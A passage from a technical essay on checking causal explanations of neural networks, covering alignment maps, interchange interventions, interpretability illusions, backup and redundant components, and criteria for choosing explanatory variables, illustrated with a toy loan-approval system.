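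Their example of a harmful re-encoding is the XOR mixture used in W. It replaces two binary variables, X₁ and X₂, with Y₁ = X₁ XOR X₂ and Y₂ = X₂. Setting X₁ to 0 then means copying the current value of Y₂ into Y₁, rather than setting Y₁ to a fixed value. Recovering X₁ also requires both new variables, so X₁ and X₂ no longer have separate cells. In the lending system, the theorem allows the lender to swap the labels 0 and 1 for income, but it gives no guarantee for W.

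A re-encoding that mixes cells can still preserve a particular explanation. Zaghw and colleagues give an example with four binary variables, where the explanation uses only X₁ XOR X₂ and X₃ XOR X₄. Replacing X₁ with X₁ XOR X₃, and X₂ with X₂ XOR X₃, mixes the two cells, but X₃ cancels out in the XOR of the two new variables. Mixing is therefore a reason to examine an explanation more closely, but it doesn't prove the explanation wrong.

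The theorem applies only after someone has chosen the cells. This is easy in the lending system, which has a separate input for each fact about the applicant, but a neural network has no obvious equivalent. In the earlier network that rotated its inputs by 20 degrees, the individual neurons were the mixed variables, and re-encoding them recovered the inputs. Researchers have good reasons to allow alignment maps, but the more freedom they allow, the more room they leave for variables like W.

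### Fitting any algorithm to any network

Sutter and colleagues show what can happen if an explainer may use any invertible alignment map. They consider an algorithm that solves a task and a neural network, and make five assumptions:

1. **Countable inputs.** One could number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of text and digital images.
2. **No lost inputs.** Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
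3. **Reachable outputs.** At every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
4. **Enough room.** Each variable in the algorithm can have its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
5. **Correct answers.** The network solves the task for every input.

By the theorem, some alignment map then makes the algorithm match the network perfectly. Every interchange intervention gives the output the algorithm predicts, including interventions that swap several variables or use values produced by earlier swaps. This holds for every algorithm that solves the task and fits in the network, so a perfect score cannot show which one the network uses.

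The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, transformers (the type of network behind most language models) with random weights almost surely satisfy the second. The third can fail if a language model's final layer is too narrow to allow each word fragment to be the top choice, but this seems to be rare in practice.

The lending system illustrates the idea of the proof. Suppose a network that has learned the lending rule has a layer with two neurons. We number the eight kinds of applicant from 1 to 8 and choose a map that re-encodes the activations for applicant k as the pair (k, k). Each coordinate alone identifies the applicant. The explainer can use the first coordinate for any variable, because the applicant's number determines the variable's value.

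The checker copies the first coordinate from applicant 3 into applicant 5, which gives the pair (3, 5). No applicant produces this pair naturally, so the explainer can choose which activations it stands for. The explainer works out what the algorithm predicts for applicant 5 with applicant 3's value of the variable, then picks activations that make the network give that decision. Each of the 56 mixed pairs can have its own activations, which keeps the map invertible. In the other eight tests, the base and source are the same applicant, so the swap changes nothing and the network already gives the right decision.

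The explanation passes all 64 tests only because the map contains a lookup table of the answers. The explainer could have built a similar table for any other algorithm that makes the right decisions. W is a milder version of this trick, because its map contains only one extra calculation, the XOR that moves the postcode.

The full proof builds such a map layer by layer and uses the spare neurons to carry earlier values forward. The proof also works with infinitely many inputs, because the inputs and swaps produce only countably many mixed states, while each output has uncountably many activations that lead to it, so the explainer never runs out of activations.

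The theorem proves that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples. Building the map requires complete knowledge of the network and the algorithm, and Sutter and colleagues describe it as a form of extreme overfitting. The theorem doesn't apply if the map must belong to a restricted class, such as rotations.

### How easily an optimiser finds such maps

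Sutter and colleagues also tested whether an optimiser could find misleading maps in practice, using three kinds of alignment map. The simplest left the neurons unchanged and searched for the best group of neurons for each variable. The second was linear, as in the original version of DAS. The third was a reversible neural network, which can compute complicated non-linear functions and still run backwards exactly.

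Their first task was the earlier one of deciding whether two pairs of objects match in the same way. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons, which answered more than 99% of cases correctly, and tested three explanations:

- The network compares the objects in each pair, then compares the two results.
- It compares the first pair as a separate step, then does everything else at once.
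- It keeps a copy of the first object and computes the answer directly from that and the other objects.

The apparent evidence about where the network makes the comparisons depended on using linear maps. With these maps, the first two explanations scored much lower in the third layer than in earlier ones, which might suggest that the network makes the comparisons early and no longer stores them separately by the third layer. Both explanations scored almost perfectly in every layer when the maps were non-linear.

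The most complex maps also reached an IIA above 80% for the first explanation on untrained networks with random weights, which had not learned to compare anything. Guessing would score about 50%.

The third explanation stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map, and it had also failed in the original DAS experiments. Sutter and colleagues found that the non-linear map scored more than 99% on its training examples when there were only 1,000 of them, but never got above 55%, even on its training examples, when there were 1.28 million. The map could memorise a small set of answers but probably lacked the capacity for a large one, so the low score does not show that the check correctly rejected the explanation.

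The network still contained the information required for the third explanation. Sutter and colleagues ran 1.28 million random inputs through it, repeated this with ten random seeds, and never found two inputs with the same activations. However, inputs that agreed on both comparisons could have very similar activations. In the third layer, the smallest distance between the activations of two such inputs was about 0.0003, compared with 0.015 for inputs that disagreed on at least one comparison. The first object was hard to recover but had not been erased, so a low score can reflect the limits of the map as well as the workings of the network.

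For the second task, Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters had to complete sentences of the kind described earlier, in which one person gives something to another. The explanation had one internal variable, which recorded whether the giver was the person named first. With non-linear maps, the explanation reached an IIA of 100% on untrained models. The two smallest models never learned the task, but the explanation still fitted them after training, though less well.

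These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task when nobody intervenes. In the experiments, every test swaps something, so the right answer can come from the map instead of the network. A checker can test whether the network solves the task by itself by including cases in which the base and source are the same input. The map cannot improve the network's answer in these cases, because encoding the activations and then decoding them leaves them unchanged.

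The untrained models are also a useful control. If a search finds an explanation that scores 100% on a trained model, but the same search also finds one that scores 100% on an untrained model of the same design, the first score is almost no evidence of what training produced. The checker should give both searches the same type of map, training data and computing budget.

The largest Pythia model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. A non-linear map with eight layers gave almost perfect scores throughout training, even before the first step. Linear maps approached a perfect score only by the end, and their scores roughly followed the model's performance. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to trust linear maps, but they cannot formally justify the preference. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy on the task, so they may also have learned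 part of the task themselves.

Success also depended on the random seed and on the names in the sentences. Of five versions of the largest model, each trained with a different seed, one never learned the task, and the search found no good non-linear map for another. The map for an untrained model failed on test sentences with names that were not in the map's training data. For the trained model, the non-linear map still scored 100% with new names, and the linear map scored reasonably well. This suggests that the untrained model's map relied on memorised names, and that testing on new material can expose some lookup tables.

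Sutter and colleagues call the remaining problem the *non-linear representation dilemma*. Linear maps may miss variables that a network stores non-linearly, but once we allow non-linear maps, we have no principled way to decide how complex they may be.

### Does a rock run every program?

Long before anyone tested explanations of neural networks, philosophers had a similar debate about what it takes for a physical system, such as a brain, to carry out a computation. An early answer was that the system's states must correspond to the states of a program, so that whenever the program moves from one state to the next, the system moves between the corresponding states.

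Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that this condition is far too easy to meet. Suppose a program passes through states P, Q, P and R. A rock also passes through a series of states, since its temperature and the positions of its atoms keep changing. If we label its first state P, its second Q, its third P and its fourth R, the rock "runs" the program. Arguments of this kind are called *triviality arguments* because, if they are right, it is trivially true that a system performs a computation. The same kind of labelling let the thermostat "explain" the lending system when nobody intervened.

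In 1996, David Chalmers proposed a repair that describes a computation as a set of components instead of a single overall state. Each component must correspond to a separate part of the system, and the causal relationships between the parts must match those in the program. The rock fails this test because the labels describe only what happened to it, not what would happen if we changed one part.

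Constructive abstraction similarly requires separate cells and correct predictions about interventions. Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows that these requirements are not enough if the explainer can re-encode the system before dividing it into parts. Geiger and colleagues, in their paper on computational explanation, describe the theorem as an even stronger triviality argument.

Geiger and colleagues are willing to say that the network implements the algorithm if a suitable re-encoding exists, however strange it looks, because the re-encoding gives perfect control over the network. Anyone who has it can set the algorithm's variables one at a time and get the results that the algorithm predicts. We could exclude strange re-encodings by requiring "natural" variables or an independent account of what the network's parts represent, but they point out that such rules would have to rest on more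 than the ability to intervene and predict.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with two small circuits for the task of comparing two pairs. The ordinary circuit checks each pair separately and then compares the results. The other circuit has one component that checks the first pair and another that computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, so no component checks the second pair. A re-encoding turns the second circuit into the first. However, the intervention "set the result for the first pair to 'same'" requires fixing one component of the second circuit and rewiring the other so that it depends only on the second pair. Many people would say that the second circuit doesn't really use the ordinary method. Geiger and colleagues think this intuition is about what makes a good explanation and gives no reason to deny that the circuit implements the method.

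On one view, an implementation explains a system's behaviour well only if it helps us predict behaviour we have not yet seen. Prediction matters because researchers usually observe a small sample of behaviour, want to know how a system will change with further training, and study tasks that have no precise boundaries. Suppose a child sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and can tell whether both pairs match or neither does, as opposed to only one. If the child does this by checking each pair and then comparing the results, we would expect the child to succeed with arrows too, as long as the child can tell up from down. An implementation that is foreign to how the child thinks is unlikely to support such predictions.

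This reply works well against lookup tables, which have no entries for new inputs. Geiger and colleagues also mention that Sutter and colleagues found the required maps hard to learn. That is less reassuring because, although the search for maps failed for one algorithm on the matching task, it succeeded with untrained language models.

The reply is weaker against W. Geiger and colleagues find it hard to imagine what more we could demand of an explanation of one precisely defined behaviour in one system at one time. The lending system fits that description, because it has only eight possible inputs and the explanation with W is right about all of them. No new kind of applicant will expose the problem, yet the explanation misleads anyone who wants to know what a higher income would do.

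Geiger and colleagues' point about change is more useful here. If a regulator bans the use of postcodes, as in the earlier example, the rule becomes Y = (A and B). Someone who has only the explanation with W might try to predict the effect of the ban by setting W to 0. This gives Y = A, so they would wrongly expect income alone to be enough. Geiger and colleagues also say that a good explanation suits the goals of the people who use it. By that standard, the lender's explanation fails because the auditor and the applicants want to change income and postcode separately.

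### Misleading directions in linear maps

Restricting alignment maps to rotations rules out lookup tables, but a rotation can still identify the wrong part of a network. In *Is this the subspace you are looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) called this an "interpretability illusion". They showed that replacing activations along one direction can change a network's behaviour by activating a parallel pathway, without controlling the feature researchers think they have found.

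A network with three hidden neurons is enough to show the mechanism. It takes a number x and outputs the same number:

$$h_1 = x, \qquad h_2 = 0, \qquad h_3 = x, \qquad \text{output} = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The third neuron alone determines the output. The first neuron records x, but the output doesn't depend on it. The second neuron could affect the output, but it is always 0.

Now rotate the axes of the first two neurons by 45 degrees and test the direction that points equally along both. Take x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source, so the base activations are (1, 0, 1) and the source activations are (5, 0, 5). Giving the base the source's position along this direction adds 2 to each of the first two neurons, which gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly what we would expect if the direction stored x. The same happens for any base x and source s:

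$$\left(x + \tfrac{s-x}{2},\; \tfrac{s-x}{2},\; x\right) \;\longrightarrow\; 2\cdot\tfrac{s-x}{2} + x = s$$

The direction gets a perfect score even though the network never uses it to compute its output. It combines a neuron that carries information but doesn't affect the output with an uninformative neuron that does. When we replace activations along the direction, a difference in the first neuron's activation also changes the second neuron's activation, which changes the output.

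Testing the neurons separately exposes the illusion. Swapping only the first or only the second leaves the output at 1, while swapping only the third changes it to 5. If we delete the first two neurons, the network still outputs x, but if we delete the third, it always outputs 0.

Deleting only the suspicious direction would be misleading. Setting the activations along it to zero gives (x/2, −x/2, x), and the output becomes −x + x = 0. This looks like strong evidence that the network needs the direction, but the second neuron has again moved away from its usual value and now cancels the third neuron's contribution. A checker should therefore examine the neurons that make up a direction, as well as the direction as a whole, to find out what a network depends on.

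These tests are easy here because each neuron has one clear role. In a large network, the checker can divide a direction into the part that affects later layers and the part that doesn't, then check whether the first part varies with the supposed variable without intervention. If it hardly varies, a successful swap probably relies on a pathway that the network does not normally use. The checker can also look for such a pathway by forcing later neurons back into their natural range, as Liu and Chen did.

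Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had helped develop DAS, published a reply in 2024. They argued, as Sutter and colleagues summarise it, that the illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating the method, and that whether something counts as an illusion depends on how we define causation.

Whether the mixed direction in the three-neuron network is a cause of the output depends on how we define a cause. It is one if a cause is anything we can change to control the output. But if a cause has to be part of the process that normally produces the output, only the third neuron qualifies. Someone who wants to monitor how the network reaches its answers, or decide which part to retrain, needs to find the third neuron, and would look in the wrong place if they relied on the mixed direction's perfect score.

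## Recognising redundant and overlapping variables

An explainer can also raise a score by adding variables. An extra variable may do nothing, repeat another variable, or cover some of the same parts of the system as another. These cases need different tests. A repeated variable is sometimes accurate because the system itself contains a duplicate.

### Idle variables and average scores

Suppose an explanation has four variables and the checker runs 100 swaps on each. One variable matters to the output, and the explanation predicts the result correctly in 60 of its tests. The other three are idle. The explanation gives them no effect, and they match parts of the system that have no effect, so all 300 of their tests pass. The average score is

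$$\frac{60 + 100 + 100 + 100}{4} = 90\%$$

The explainer can raise the average further by adding more idle variables. With 9 of them the average is 96%, and with 39 it is 99%, although the explanation is no better at predicting what the important variable does. This only works when the check reports an average, as checks in neural network studies usually do. If every test has to pass, the 40 failures are enough to reject the explanation.

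The checker should therefore score each variable separately. Even the 60% may be too generous, for the same reason as the worthless 81% match for M. It could come from 50 correct predictions of no change and 50 predictions of change, of which only 10 were correct. The score on predicted changes would then be 20%. Idle variables never predict a change, so they cannot raise this score.

However, counting only predicted changes misses the changes that an explanation fails to predict. In the lending system, swapping the postcode alone changes the decision in 24 of the 64 pairs. An explanation in which the postcode has no effect predicts no change in any of them, so its 24 mistakes would not count. The checker should keep every test in which either the prediction or the system's output changes.

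A variable can also appear to have no effect because the tests never vary it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of copying activations between the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". This finds the parts of a language model that process the difference between the two people. It misses any part that determines that the answer should be a country, because both prompts have a country as the answer. They recommend confirming an explanation with inputs that vary all of its variables.

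Some idle variables belong in an explanation. An auditor may want to know that the lender ignores an applicant's sex, and including sex as an idle variable states this clearly. The checker should test such a claim by looking for applicants whose decision changes when the variable changes, and report the result separately from the score for the other variables.

### Two copies of the postcode

Suppose the lender stores each applicant's postcode twice, once from the application form (Z₁) and once from a credit file (Z₂), and either copy is enough for approval:

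Y = (A and B) or Z₁ or Z₂

The two copies normally agree, so there are still eight kinds of applicant. The table shows how many of the eight get a different decision after each intervention.

| Intervention | Decisions changed (of 8) |
|---|---|
| Set Z₁ to 0 | 0 |
| Set Z₂ to 0 | 0 |
| Set both to 0 | 3 |
| Set Z₁ to 1 | 3 |
| Set Z₂ to 1 | 3 |

Someone who switches off only one copy at a time would conclude that postcode doesn't matter. A lender could also choose which copy its explanation uses. If a regulator objects to the postcode on the form, the lender can offer the explanation Y = (A and B) or Z₂, with Z₁ as an idle variable. This predicts all eight decisions correctly, even after the regulator deletes the postcode from the form. If the regulator objects to the copy in the credit file instead, the lender can swap Z₁ and Z₂ in the explanation.

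Switching a copy on exposes the false explanation. When the regulator sets Z₁ to 1 for applicants outside the favoured postcode, three of the four kinds go from refusal to approval, and the fourth, with both income and savings, stays approved. The explanation predicts no change for any of them. Swapping values between applicants would also catch the error, because some swaps turn Z₁ on. The explanation fails 12 of the 64 swaps of Z₁.

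Philosophers call an effect *overdetermined* when it has several causes that would each have been enough to produce it. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies an example from the philosopher Ned Hall to neural networks. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time, and the bottle breaks. It would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so a theory that requires each cause to make a difference by itself implies that neither throw was a cause. In a related case, *preemption*, Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's would have broken the bottle if hers had missed.

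Mueller thinks researchers should not accept missing a few such causes to make the search faster. Networks may store some kinds of information redundantly more often than others, so the omissions would be biased towards those kinds. Mueller recommends switching components on as well as off, but acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated exact, simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Network components often add to each other's effects, in which case removing one still makes a visible difference.

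A preference for small explanations makes duplicates easier to miss. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* that when two parts of a network act like the inputs to an OR gate, a circuit needs only one of them to reproduce the output, so a search for the smallest accurate circuit drops the other. Testing every combination of components would find both, but is too slow. Their method combines two quicker tests. The first replaces normal activations to see what breaks the behaviour. The second restores normal activations in an altered run to see what repairs it, and can find both inputs to an OR gate because restoring either one is enough.

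### Backup behaviour in language models

Language models often compensate when researchers remove part of them. The best-known example is GPT-2 completing the earlier sentence about John giving Mary a drink. Three *attention heads*, components that move information between positions in the text, copy the right name to the output. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the model preferred the right name to the wrong one. Removing all three heads only reduced this preference from 2.57 to 2.29.

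Eight other heads, which earlier researchers had identified as backups, compensated for much of the loss. Their direct contribution to the right answer rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues removed the three main heads and held the eight backups at their original outputs, the preference fell by a further 0.57, so the change in the backups had been preserving part of the preference.

Gong and colleagues also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component if one looks only at its activation, its gradient and the effect of removing it alone. They therefore measure how much the effect of removing a component grows once the main components have gone:

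growth = effect of removal without the main components − effect of removal with them

With Z₁ as the main component in the lending system, switching off Z₂ changes no decisions while Z₁ is working but changes three when Z₁ is off, so Z₂ has a growth of 3. An idle field, such as the time of day, has a growth of 0. The published method measures changes in the model's whole output distribution instead of counting decisions.

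In GPT-2, this measure ranked a known backup above another randomly chosen head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing a different set of three heads did similar damage but lowered the figure to about 40%, which suggests that the result depends on removing the right heads. The measure was less impressive across 12 tests on several mechanisms, where its average rank correlation with the repair each head actually performed was only 0.12. It is therefore a reasonable way to decide where to look for duplicates, but the checker still has to test the candidates.

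Researchers disagree about whether such components are spare copies. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the compensation in the GPT-2 task to two heads that normally push against the right answer. Removing the main heads weakens this opposition, so the model appears to repair itself. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) also found compensation on ordinary text, though it was incomplete and noisy.

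Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that opposition explains much more of this behaviour. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the effect on the answer. Instead of simply deleting this signal, they varied its strength, λ, from 1 (normal) through 0 (no difference between true and false) to −1 (reversed). They then measured how much each later component contributed to the right answer:

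$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here "own" is the part of the contribution that does not depend on the signal, and γ is the strength and direction of the dependence. Suppose own = 1 and γ = −2. The component contributes −1 when the signal is normal and +1 when the signal is absent. To someone who only deletes the signal, the component seems to start helping, but it follows the same rule in both cases. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative γ a *counterweight*.

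Of the 81 later components Ahmad and colleagues examined, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the contributions at intermediate strengths fairly well. In GPT-2, seven of the ten heads they could test on the name task followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights. The figure of 52 out of 68 is not an estimate of how common counterweights are, because they selected components with recognisable links to words about truth or falsity, and the true-or-false experiments cover one kind of question and one position in the text.

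A checker can distinguish the two possibilities by changing the main signal gradually. A spare part should do nothing until the signal falls below some level, whereas a counterweight should respond in proportion to the change. The distinction affects what belongs in the explanation, because leaving out a dormant spare causes errors only when something else fails, but leaving out a counterweight misdescribes how the model normally reaches its answer.

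Heads labelled "backup" can also behave differently from one another. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, replaced head activations in GPT-2 with those from prompts containing different names. They studied four backup heads that resemble the main ones, and three had about the same effect whether or not the main heads were working. Another backup head grew in importance from 0.05 to 0.31, and another went from hurting the right answer by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24.

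Vaidyanathan and colleagues show how to separate individual effects from joint ones. For two parts, P and Q,

effect of removing both = effect of P + effect of Q + interaction

For the two copies of the postcode, this gives 3 = 0 + 0 + 3, so the whole effect comes from the interaction. Interactions can also be negative. Replacing the activations of the 26 heads in the known GPT-2 circuit reduced the preference for the right name by 4.75, while replacing those of all 144 heads reduced it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit increase this preference when the circuit is working but reduce it when the circuit is not.

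Components can have a much larger joint effect than tests of each one alone suggest. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, trained ten small transformers to sort numbers and identified components that seemed unimportant when removed individually. Removing one of these reduced accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing all of them in a network reduced it by 43.8. Part of this difference comes from removing more components. But in one network, removing them individually slightly improved accuracy on average, while removing them together reduced it from 73% to zero.

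### Variables that share parts of the system

Even if the lending system stores the postcode only once, an explanation can include two postcode variables computed from that field. These variables overlap, so nobody can set one without affecting the other.

Beckers and Halpern illustrate overlap with a 100-by-100 grid of black or white pixels. One high-level variable, UH, counts the black pixels in the upper half, and another, LH, counts those in the left half. Each can take any value from 0 to 5,000, but both counts include the 2,500 pixels in the upper-left quarter. These pixels add the same amount to both counts, so UH and LH can differ only because of the upper-right and lower-left quarters, and by at most 2,500. About a quarter of the pairs of values can therefore never occur.

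This also means that no low-level intervention counts as setting UH alone. Such an intervention would have to leave LH free to take any value, but if UH is 5,000, for example, LH must be at least 2,500. The derived intervention map allows the checker to set UH and LH together, and the description passes under those joint interventions.

Suppose an alarm sounds when UH, the number of black pixels in the upper half, is above 4,000. An explainer might propose that the alarm needs both UH above 4,000 and LH above 1,500. Whenever UH is above 4,000, more than 1,500 of the pixels shared by the two halves must be black, so LH is above 1,500 too. The two rules therefore agree on every picture. A test with UH at 4,500 and LH at 1,000 would separate them, but no such picture exists. The explanation passes the check but wrongly suggests that the lower-left quarter matters.

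Beckers and Halpern point out that a single count of the black pixels in the upper and left halves together would satisfy the definition of strong abstraction. But that count would not explain the alarm. A total of 4,500 could mean 4,500 in the upper half and none in the lower left, or 2,000 in the upper half and 2,500 in the lower left, and only the first picture sets off the alarm. Counting each quarter separately would be better, because the checker could then change the lower-left quarter alone and see that the alarm is unaffected.

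Overlap can hide the postcode in the original lending system as well. The lender defines V₁ as "meets the income criterion" and V₂ as "meets the savings criterion", with

V₁ = A or Z, V₂ = B or Z, Y = V₁ and V₂

This looks like a sensible rule that requires both income and savings. It gives the right decision for all eight kinds of applicant, because (A or Z) and (B or Z) is logically the same as (A and B) or Z. The favoured postcode satisfies both criteria, but it does not appear in the equation for Y.

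| Values copied from the source applicant | Correct predictions (of 64) |
|---|---|
| V₁ only (income and postcode) | 52 |
| V₂ only (savings and postcode) | 52 |
| V₁ and V₂ together | 64 |

Suppose a base applicant has no savings and the wrong postcode, and a source applicant has the right postcode. Copying the source's values for V₁ also copies the postcode, so the system approves the loan. The explanation predicts refusal because it keeps V₂ at 0. If the lender persuades the checker that the criteria should only be changed together because they share a field, all the failures disappear.

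Beckers and Halpern give an abstract version of this pair of variables and show that it can pass as a τ-abstraction if every allowed intervention sets the shared variable to 0. For the lender, that would mean setting every applicant's postcode to an unfavoured one during the tests, so the tests could not reveal the postcode's effect.

In neural networks, variables can overlap when an explainer searches for each one separately, because the searches may choose directions that are not at right angles. If the angle between two directions is 60 degrees, moving the activations by one unit along one direction also moves them by half a unit along the other. Searching for both variables within a single rotation avoids this, because the checker can then assign them separate coordinates.

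### When overlap is impossible

The earlier result that strong abstractions between linear models are constructive rests on a theorem that rules out overlap. *Learning Causal Abstractions of Linear Structural Causal Models* proves that different high-level variables must depend on separate sets of low-level variables. Besides linear models, a linear state map and no cancelling causal paths, the theorem assumes that:

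- the state map can produce every high-level state
- the definition of abstraction covers all interventions that set variables to fixed values, at both levels
- there are no hidden common causes or selection effects

Explanatory variables that share a component cause the same problem as mass did in the description of a falling object. If an explanation uses the sums X₁ + X₃ and X₂ + X₃, setting X₃ alone counts as doing nothing, even though it can change both sums.

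The same paper also shows that, under the same assumptions, if one high-level variable directly affects another, every low-level variable used to compute the first must have a causal path to some low-level variable used to compute the second. An explainer therefore cannot pad the first variable's cell with low-level variables that have no such path.

These results don't automatically apply to neural networks, which are not linear, or to yes-or-no systems such as the lender's. The theorem doesn't cover the pixel counts either, because although they are linear, the checker cannot set them separately. Where the theorem doesn't apply, the checker has to look for overlap directly.

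### Honest duplicates

An explanation of the lender's system, which stores the postcode twice, should be able to include both copies, because someone who wants to stop the system from using postcodes needs to know that deleting one copy will achieve nothing. If the question is only whether postcode affects the decision, one variable covering both copies is enough, and the checker can set them together.

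A rule that always favours fewer variables would penalise the more informative explanation. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) describes this risk for a method that splits a network's weights into separate mechanisms and rewards explanations that use few of them. If several mechanisms do the same job, the method is likely to treat some as inactive. The paper reports preliminary evidence that one of its decompositions missed duplicates in this way. Someone using such a decomposition to erase a fact from a model could therefore leave a copy of the fact behind.

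### Tests that tell the cases apart

**Joint interventions** distinguish idle variables from duplicates. The checker switches variables off one at a time, then in groups, and repeats the tests by switching them on. Switching an idle variable changes nothing in any combination. Switching off either copy of the postcode alone changes nothing, but switching off both changes three decisions.

Four yes-or-no variables have only 16 combinations of values, so the checker can try them all. Trying every combination is impractical for all the components of a network. GPT-2's 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs, even before counting larger groups. The checker can use the growth measure to choose which groups to test, as long as the explainer does not choose them.

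The checker should also remove each variable from the explanation in turn, adjust the remaining equations, and repeat the tests. If no prediction gets worse, the variable adds nothing to the answers those tests cover. Removing Z₂ from the explanation of the system with two postcodes leaves Y = (A and B) or Z₁. That equation wrongly predicts three refusals when the checker switches off Z₁, so Z₂ belongs in any explanation that treats the copies separately.

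This test cannot find a duplicate that the explanation leaves out. To look for one, the checker can switch off everything the explanation lists and see whether the behaviour remains. If the explanation lists only income, savings and Z₁, setting all three to 0 still leaves four of the eight kinds of applicant approved, because Z₂ is still working. In a neural network, if the behaviour disappears, that is weaker evidence that nothing is missing, because the remaining components may push towards the wrong answer, as they do in GPT-2.

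**Trying to set every combination** reveals overlap, but the checker should use the low-level contents of the cells because the high-level values can be misleading. For example, V₁ uses income and postcode, and V₂ uses savings and postcode. All four combinations of their high-level values occur among real applicants, so listing those values would not reveal the overlap. Each pair of fields has four possible settings, which would give 16 combinations if the pairs were separate, but only eight are possible because the shared postcode cannot be 0 for one variable and 1 for the other. The checker can then ask for variables that use separate fields, or require the explainer to justify each missing combination.

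## Choosing constraints on admissible variables

Instead of testing for each kind of bad variable separately, a checker can restrict in advance which variables an explainer may use. The difficulty is that a rule strict enough to exclude a misleading variable may also exclude an honest one. We can compare the candidate rules on the lending system, which approves an applicant who has both income (A) and savings (B), or the favoured postcode (Z). The honest explanation is Y = M or Z, where M = (A and B). A good rule would admit it and exclude these three:

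- C, "qualifies for a loan", absorbs the postcode and leaves only the equation Y = C.
- W replaces the postcode. It is 1 when an applicant has either income or the favoured postcode but not both, so income gets credit for the postcode's effect.
- The one-copy explanation concerns the lender that stores the postcode twice, as Z₁ and Z₂. Its equation is Y = M or Z₂, with Z₁ as an idle variable.

### Woodward's criteria

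Woodward proposed the best-known list of criteria in 2016. Rice (2024), in *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice*, sets out all seven, which come to roughly this:

1. It is clear what would happen if someone intervened on the variable.
2. Intervening on it has unambiguous effects on the other variables of interest.
3. One can, in principle, set it independently of the other variables.
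4. The variables satisfy the causal Markov condition, so that each is independent of everything except its effects once we know its direct causes.
5. The causal relationships are as close to deterministic as possible.
6. The relationships are stable when background conditions change.
7. The resulting causal graph shows correctly what depends on what.

Woodward justifies these criteria by arguing that variables that meet them better serve the goal of causal explanation. Rice objects that many scientific models have other goals, for which the criteria give no guidance. This objection matters little here, because a causal consistency check always tests a causal explanation.

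C meets all seven criteria if the decision is the only effect of interest. Setting C to 1 always leads to approval, C is the only explanatory variable and so need not be set independently of any other, and the relationship is deterministic and stable. The seventh criterion excludes the one-copy explanation, whose graph has no arrow from Z₁ to the decision. But a checker can apply that criterion only by finding out what the decision depends on, which is the purpose of the check. The second and third criteria are therefore the most useful.

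### Setting variables independently

Philosophers call the third criterion *independent fixability*. McDonald, in *Causal Models and Metaphysics*, says that every value of each variable must be possible together with every combination of values of the others. This rules out the two overlapping pixel counts from the previous section, because a picture whose upper half is completely black cannot have an empty left half.

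It does not rule out W. All eight combinations of A, B and W are possible, because any combination of A and W corresponds to some postcode. The two overlapping lending criteria, "income or postcode" and "savings or postcode", also pass if the checker looks only at their values.

The criterion also depends on what we count as possible. McDonald gives the example of a train that can take the left or the right track to a station. If there could only ever be one train, the two tracks cannot both be occupied, so a single variable with two values should represent which one is occupied. If there could have been a second train, we need two variables. If we use two variables, switching the train to the right-hand track counts as a cause of its arrival, even though it would have arrived anyway, whereas it doesn't count as a cause if we use one.

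The lender's two copies of the postcode raise the same problem. They match for every real applicant, so if only real applicants count as possible, neither copy can change without the other, and the criterion excludes the honest explanation that lists both. If a regulator can edit the stored records, the copies can differ and the explanation passes. The checker should therefore decide what may vary before applying the criterion. If the aim is to stop a system from using postcodes, the checker should count editing each copy separately as possible.

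### Unambiguous interventions

The second criterion excludes ambiguous variables such as total cholesterol. Dong specifies more exactly when an intervention on X is good enough for studying its effect on Y. First, the effect must be determinate under an *ideal intervention*, which overrides everything else that normally sets X, affects Y only through X, and is independent of Y's other causes. Second, researchers must be able to work out that effect from the intervention actually available, even if that intervention is not ideal.

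This distinction helps when two ways of setting a variable give different results. The variable may be too coarse, in which case the researcher has to split it, because a better experiment won't help. Or one of the interventions may have had a side effect, in which case the variable may be fine. A similar disagreement arose in medicine when some epidemiologists argued that obesity has no defined effect on mortality, because the risk of death depends on whether people change their weight through diet or exercise. *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* replies that the effect does not depend on the method, because it is defined by a hypothetical minimal intervention that does only what is needed to set the level of obesity.

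An explainer could use this reply to defend a coarse variable by stipulating that "setting C to 1" means changing as few facts about the applicant as possible. For an applicant with savings but no income and the wrong postcode, the smallest change is either a new income or a new postcode. Both lead to approval, but only the approval based on income would remain if the postcode were then set to 0. C therefore passes the criterion if the decision is the only effect, but fails if the checker also lists "the decision with the postcode set to 0" as an effect. M passes in both cases.

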